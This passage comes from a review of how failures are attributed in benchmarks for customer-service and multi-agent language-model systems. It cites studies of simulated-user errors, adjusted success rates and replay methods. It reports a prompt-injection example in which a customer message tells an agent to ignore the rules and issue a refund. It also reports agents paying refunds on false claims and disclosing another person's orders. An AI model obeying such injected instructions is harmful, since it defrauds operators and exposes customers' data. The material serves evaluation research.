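*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has tools too. For instance, the agent cannot switch off airplane mode on the customer's phone and has to talk the customer through it. To check how often simulated customers make errors, two people compared the customer's behaviour in each conversation with its instructions. They classed an error as task-critical if it made the task impossible to complete, for example because the customer pursued the wrong goal or changed something irreversibly, and as task-benign otherwise.

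| Domain | Conversations | With task-critical errors | With harmless errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) |

A task-critical error is sufficient for failure in the sense used earlier, since no response by the agent could have saved the task. But the two readers judged this from the transcripts, without testing other responses. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rates in telecom to the simulated phone, which limits what the customer can see and do. Differences in the tasks across the three domains may also explain part of the gap.

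*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a later extension, found fewer critical errors by the simulated customer. In its banking domain, the agent has to find the relevant rules among about 700 documents. Two people with customer-service expertise read 194 conversations, two for each task, and found task-critical errors in only four. Even the best agent completed only about a quarter of the tasks, so the simulated customer's errors can explain very few of the failures.

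A false statement by the simulated customer can be part of the test, like a cut-in by B, rather than an error. In one banking task, the customer claims that the bank has approved all the disputed transactions, although the agent has just seen that a dispute is still under review. Many agents pay out the credits without checking, and the failure counts against them.

In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) try to prevent errors by the simulated user by restricting what it knows. Each of their 516 tasks comes with a short list of questions and answers. When the agent asks something, the simulated user looks for a matching question on the list and gives the answer in its own words. If it finds none, it tells the agent to decide for itself. The researchers read 312 replies and found four that were wrong.

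The list also helps testers attribute failures, because they can check whether the agent asked for what it needed. In failed tasks, agents asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions. Two counterfactual runs suggest that asking was a large part of the difficulty. An agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% of the tasks when it had all the answers from the start and 12.8% when the user refused to answer anything. In the normal test, which also required it to ask every necessary question, it scored 41.8%.

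### One agent with seven different customers

The choice of simulated customer can change an agent's score considerably. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested a single agent, GPT-5.5, on 375 tasks in four domains and changed only the model that played the customer. Across seven customer models, the agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 overall and from 0.64 to 0.92 in the airline domain. They ran each task only once with each customer, but the 15-point difference in the overall average is too large to be chance. A developer who compared two agents using different simulated customers could easily mistake a difference between the customers for a difference between the agents.

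Restricting the customer's knowledge may reduce this problem. In AppWorld-UL, the GPT-5.5 agent scored between 39.2% and 44.5% with three models simulating the user. However, all three came from OpenAI, whereas Jain and Sandhu used models from several developers, including some small models.

Jain and Sandhu also had a language model judge whether each customer had followed its instructions. In 134 conversations, the customer strayed from its goal, for instance by stopping too early or accepting a forbidden outcome. This lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 52 percentage points. In 480 conversations, the customer gave away information before the agent asked for it. This changed the success rate by only about 4 points on average, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful conversations, so the test it passed was easier than the designers intended.

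The customer broke at least one of its instructions in 24.4% of the conversations that counted as successes. In one of them, it said it was turning off airplane mode but never did. The true rate may be higher, because the judge missed some errors. A mechanical check found 54 telecom runs in which the customer had failed to carry out a required action, and the judge had passed the customer on every criterion in 23 of them.

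A simulated customer could also favour one agent over another, perhaps because it uses the same model as the agent it favours. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users to see whether existing quality checks would detect them. One fault made the user excuse a chosen agent's mistakes and praise its work. The three sets of checks they tested each detected five or six of the ten faults, and all three missed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. A new set of checks detected all ten, but this is weaker evidence of its quality because the researchers designed it in response to the gaps that these same faults had revealed.

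### Real customers fail differently

For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to carry out τ-bench retail tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. The researchers then took 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, matched for difficulty, and judged who had caused each failure.

| Failed conversations with | Caused by the agent | Caused by the user | Caused by both | Other causes |
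|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 48.9% | 40.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| People | 24.5% | 62.2% | 11.1% | 2.2% |

The agent's share of the failures was twice as large with simulated users as with real people. Seshadri and colleagues attribute the people's errors to ambiguity, misunderstanding and requests that the people only partly carried out. The samples are small, and the true difference in the agent's share could be anywhere from about 5 to 44 percentage points, but the result suggests that a developer who relies on simulated users will put too much effort into how the agent carries out clear requests and too little into how it handles unclear ones.

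Kantharuban and Mueller got a very different figure with human users, attributing only 21% of failures to the user in 483 airline and retail conversations with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Their study used a newer agent, different tasks and a different labelling method. Seshadri and colleagues labelled the failures themselves, while Kantharuban and Mueller had a language model name the main cause of each failure, after a researcher had reviewed three batches of 100 labels. Their labels also included a separate category for faults in the test environment, such as a limit on the number of turns.

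In both cases, the people were acting out tasks that someone else had written. In the experiment, a participant who forgets that the replacement lamp should be silver has made a user error. Real customers know which lamp they want but may explain it badly, and a good agent would ask them to clarify. The share of failures attributed to users therefore depends partly on how much help the labellers expect from the agent.

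### Why removing user errors can mislead

A tester might simply discard every failure that the user or the environment caused. Kantharuban and Mueller calculate such an adjusted success rate as follows:

adjusted success = successes / (successes + failures caused by the agent)

For the conversations with people, this raises the success rate from 61% to 75%. Of every 100 conversations, about 61 succeeded, the agent caused about 20 failures, and the calculation leaves out the other 19. If all 19 would have failed even with a perfect user and a perfect environment, the agent's success rate would be 61%, and if all 19 would have succeeded, it would be 80%. The 75% figure assumes they would have succeeded as often as the rest.

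That assumption is doubtful because users probably make more errors in long, complicated tasks, which are also harder for the agent. The adjusted rate may therefore be too high. It also includes successes in which a user error, such as volunteering information too early, made the task easier.

Comparisons between agents can go wrong in another way. Suppose that two agents each have 100 conversations, with these invented results:

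| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 60 | 50 |
| Failures caused by the agent | 30 | 20 |
| Failures caused by the user | 10 | 30 |
| Success rate | 60% | 50% |
| Adjusted success rate | 67% | 71% |

Y looks better after the adjustment, although it completed fewer tasks. Perhaps Y asks confusing questions, and 20 of its users' errors were wrong answers to them. In that case, clearer questions would have prevented those errors, so Y's wording is a but-for cause of the failures. If we count those 20 failures against Y, its adjusted rate falls to 50/90, or 56%. The same problem arises in driving when B reacts to what S does, because excusing S for B's mistakes also excuses S for provoking them.

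Discarding failures attributed to the user could hide unequal service. In the experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If labellers blame the user for misunderstandings, leaving out those failures would make the gap look smaller than it is.

Kantharuban and Mueller warn that the adjusted rates compare separately selected samples, and their results show how different the samples can be. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the user, given profiles of the real users through a method called RealUserSim, the agent's success rate was 0.29, less than half the rate with people. The adjusted rate was 0.74, almost the same as the 0.75 for people. But the adjustment kept about 81 of every 100 conversations with people and only 39 of every 100 with this simulated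 user, so the similar adjusted rates don't reflect that the simulated user ruined most of the tasks.

A counterfactual run avoids this selection. The tester replaces the user's mistaken message with a correct one and lets the conversation continue from there. The agent then gets a result on every task, but someone has to decide what a correct user would have written.

### Which step caused a team's failure?

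Language-model agents also work in teams, where one might plan, another search the web and a third write code. When the team gets the wrong answer, its developers want to know which agent to fix. All the agents usually belong to the system under test, so the aim is to find the fault rather than to excuse any of them.

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 failed runs in which experts marked one step as the cause. It looks for the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let aₜ be what the team did at step t, and let a′ₜ be a correct action in its place. Step t qualifies if:

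- the run fails with aₜ, and
- the run succeeds with a′ₜ, when the team continues from there.

The answer is the smallest t that qualifies. This is the but-for test with a correct action as the alternative, plus a rule for choosing among several but-for causes.

In the 20 m cut-in, B's lane change and S's slow reaction were both but-for causes of the crash, but the Who&When rule counts only B as the cause because its lane change came first. That would be a poor way to test S, but it can be reasonable for a team. If a planner asks for the wrong document and a writer then fails to notice, correcting the planner's request makes the writer's oversight harmless. The developers would still want to know that the writer does not check its sources, because the planner may not be at fault next time.

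### Reading the record or running it again

The easiest way to find the step that caused a failure is to ask a language model to read the record and identify it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best such judge identified the right step only about 14% of the time on the Who&When benchmark. That figure dates from 2025, and today's much stronger models may do better. But even a stronger model that only reads the record can only predict what would have happened if a step had been different.

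Other methods run the task again. AgenTracer replaces an action with a correct one, which follows the Who&When definition closely. DoVer edits a recorded run to check whether a suspected cause is the real one. Causal Agent Replay instead lets the same agent make the same decision again. It works in five steps:

1. Record every message, action and tool result, and score the outcome.
2. Restore the exact situation in which the agent made one of its decisions.
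3. Let the same model decide again and carry on from there, making every later decision afresh.
4. Repeat this many times and calculate how often the bad outcome still occurs, with a confidence interval.
5. Do the same for every decision, and name the last one for which deciding again clearly makes the bad outcome less likely.

In Shah's example, a customer's message contains an instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The probabilities in this table are invented:

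| Decision that the agent makes again | Chance that it still issues the refund |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 30% |
| Decide to refund | 30% |
| Issue the refund | 98% |
| Write the confirmation | 100% |

Looking up the order seems to matter as much as deciding to refund, but only because the runs that repeat the lookup also repeat the decision to refund. The method therefore selects the last decision with a clear effect. With 20 runs for each decision, the difference between 98% and 100% would normally be too small to detect, so the method selects the decision to refund. This agrees with common sense, since issuing the refund merely carried out that decision.

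However, this rule can give a worse answer when the experiment is more precise. With 1,000 runs for each decision, the agent would hold back the refund about 20 times at the third step. The tester could then be confident that this step has an effect, and the method would select it instead. Setting a minimum effect size in advance would prevent this.

The method also depends on the agent being inconsistent. If the agent obeyed the hidden instruction every time, the refund would follow in every run and no decision would stand out. The method can therefore diagnose an agent that makes the mistake 30% of the time, but not a worse one that always makes it. Similarly, testing whether S might have reacted sooner on another attempt would reveal nothing if S always takes 1.5 s. Shah's software can also force a chosen action or switch to another model from a given step onwards. Switching models is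 the closest option here to using a reference driver.

When a failure requires two bad decisions, Shah uses Shapley values to divide the responsibility, because looking at one decision at a time can count the same harm twice.

The evidence that the method works is limited. Shah tested it on small artificial models with known causes. In one, the second of three steps decided the outcome, and the method identified it. In another, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. Those steps received shares of 0.44 and 0.45, an irrelevant third step received almost nothing, and the total was 0.909, very close to the correct 0.91. These tests show that the calculations are right, but not that the method finds the cause when a real agent fails. The refund demonstration used simulated tools because a real refund can't be repeated hundreds of times. Each rerun must also restore everything that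 affected the original run, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp's snapshot experiment showed that this is harder than it looks.

### Can several answers be right?

Who&When accepts only one step as the correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a mistake. One expert may think a team should have searched the web first and blame the agent that started writing code. Another may accept the decision to write code and blame a later error in the code.

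To find out how common this is, they hired three experts with at least five years' experience in AI. Each independently read 289 records of team runs and marked every step that contributed to failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

Some of this disagreement is probably due to carelessness, since an expert who spends half an hour reading 33 steps can miss one. Some of it could arise because a failure had several but-for causes, in which case everyone may be right. A counterfactual run could help with both by showing whether correcting a step would have made the task succeed. It could not show whether the team should have searched the web first, because that depends on how a competent team works.

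Next, In and colleagues asked language models to find the faulty steps. They ran each model three times and ranked the steps by how often that model picked them. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are highest when the steps that most experts blamed come first.

| | Hand-built teams (33 steps on average) | Automatically built teams (8 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.13 | 0.31 |
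| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, once each | 0.49 | 0.82 |

The researchers conclude that language models are much better at attribution than their Who&When scores indicated, and they fault that benchmark for allowing only one answer. The results partly support this, since even GPT-4.1, an older model, did far better than chance. But 0.43 can't be compared with 14%, because a ranking score is more lenient than a test of whether the model names one exact step. The scores also measure only agreement with experts who read the same records. Nobody reran the tasks, so even a step chosen by all three experts and the model might not have affected the outcome.

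Mixing models from different developers improved the results more than running one model several times. Disagreement between the models could also help testers spot failures that need a closer look or a counterfactual run.

### Repairs that work only together

Sometimes no single correction would have saved the task. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, therefore look for the smallest sets of corrections that work. Let h(K) be 1 if the team succeeds in enough reruns when the tester corrects the messages in set K, and 0 otherwise. K is a minimal repair if:

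- h(K) = 1, and
- h(L) = 0 for every smaller set L within K, including the empty set.

The result is a list of all minimal repairs up to a chosen size. This list is more informative than a ranking, as the crashes discussed earlier show. In the 20 m cut-in, either keeping B in its lane or making S react sooner prevents the crash, so there are two repairs with one change each. When S and B hit a motorcycle at the same time, only changing both prevents the crash, so there is one repair with two changes. A ranking by Shapley values gives S and B equal shares in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

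Trying every set soon requires many tests. With ten messages, there are ten single corrections and 45 pairs, which makes 56 tests including the original run. Li and colleagues use a diagram of which message influenced which to reduce this number. They ignore messages that could not have affected the result and test the rest one at a time. They then test pairs of messages from different agents if neither message influenced the other and both fed into a later step. They skip any pair in which one correction was enough by itself.

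On 90 artificial workflows, this method found all the minimal repairs with an average of 25 tests instead of 56. It also found them all in 24 arithmetic tasks that a team of four language-model agents carried out. In eight of those tasks, two wrong messages both needed correcting, and methods that corrected one message at a time found the repair in none of the eight.

These conditions were favourable because the researchers had planted the errors themselves and so had a correct version of every message. In a real failure, somebody would first have to write the correct versions. The search also depends heavily on the diagram. When the researchers hid 10% of its connections, the method found the complete list in only 55% of cases. The method also does not look for pairs in which one faulty message influenced the other, although a mistake that a later agent fails to correct must be one of the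 more common ways for a team to fail.

### What carries over from driving

Several of Kantharuban and Mueller's examples closely resemble the driving cases. One simulated customer approved the last change to an order and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got a chance to make the change. Similarly, nothing S did could have helped in the 5 m cut-in. In another conversation, a customer falsely claimed that the airline had cancelled a flight, and the agent paid a refund without checking. The false claim and the missing check were both but-for causes, as in the 20 m cut-in, and the check was the agent's job.

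A third customer switched between several identities. That made the original task hopeless, but the agent also accepted one of the false identities and disclosed another person's orders. These two violations need separate verdicts, as do the impact and the dragging in San Francisco. Both cannot be recorded with a single main-cause label for the whole conversation.

Duties are in some ways clearer here than on the road, because the agent has a written policy and the simulated customer has written instructions, and a tester can check whether either was breached. But the policy mostly covers matters such as who may have a refund, not how a competent agent conducts a conversation, such as how many times it should ask before it acts. No standard comparable to UN Regulation 157 describes a competent and careful customer-service agent. Chen and colleagues penalise an agent for leaving out a necessary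 question but not for asking extra ones, because some of those may be reasonable.

A tester could use the best available model as the reference, but that would be a lenient standard. In τ-Knowledge, the best agent failed about three-quarters of the tasks, and even when given all the necessary documents, the best model completed only 39.7%. Yet reviewers had checked by hand that every task was possible. If the tester excused every failure that the best model shared, most of the tasks would no longer count. The standard would also change with each new model.

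The move to language weakens the sufficiency test most. S can brake anywhere between 0 and 8 m/s², and a simulator can try that range in small steps, but an agent can reply to a confused customer in endlessly many ways. If one reply in a rerun saves the task, the tester knows that the customer's error was not sufficient for the failure. The tester can't conclude that the error was sufficient even after a thousand replies fail, because a better one may still exist.
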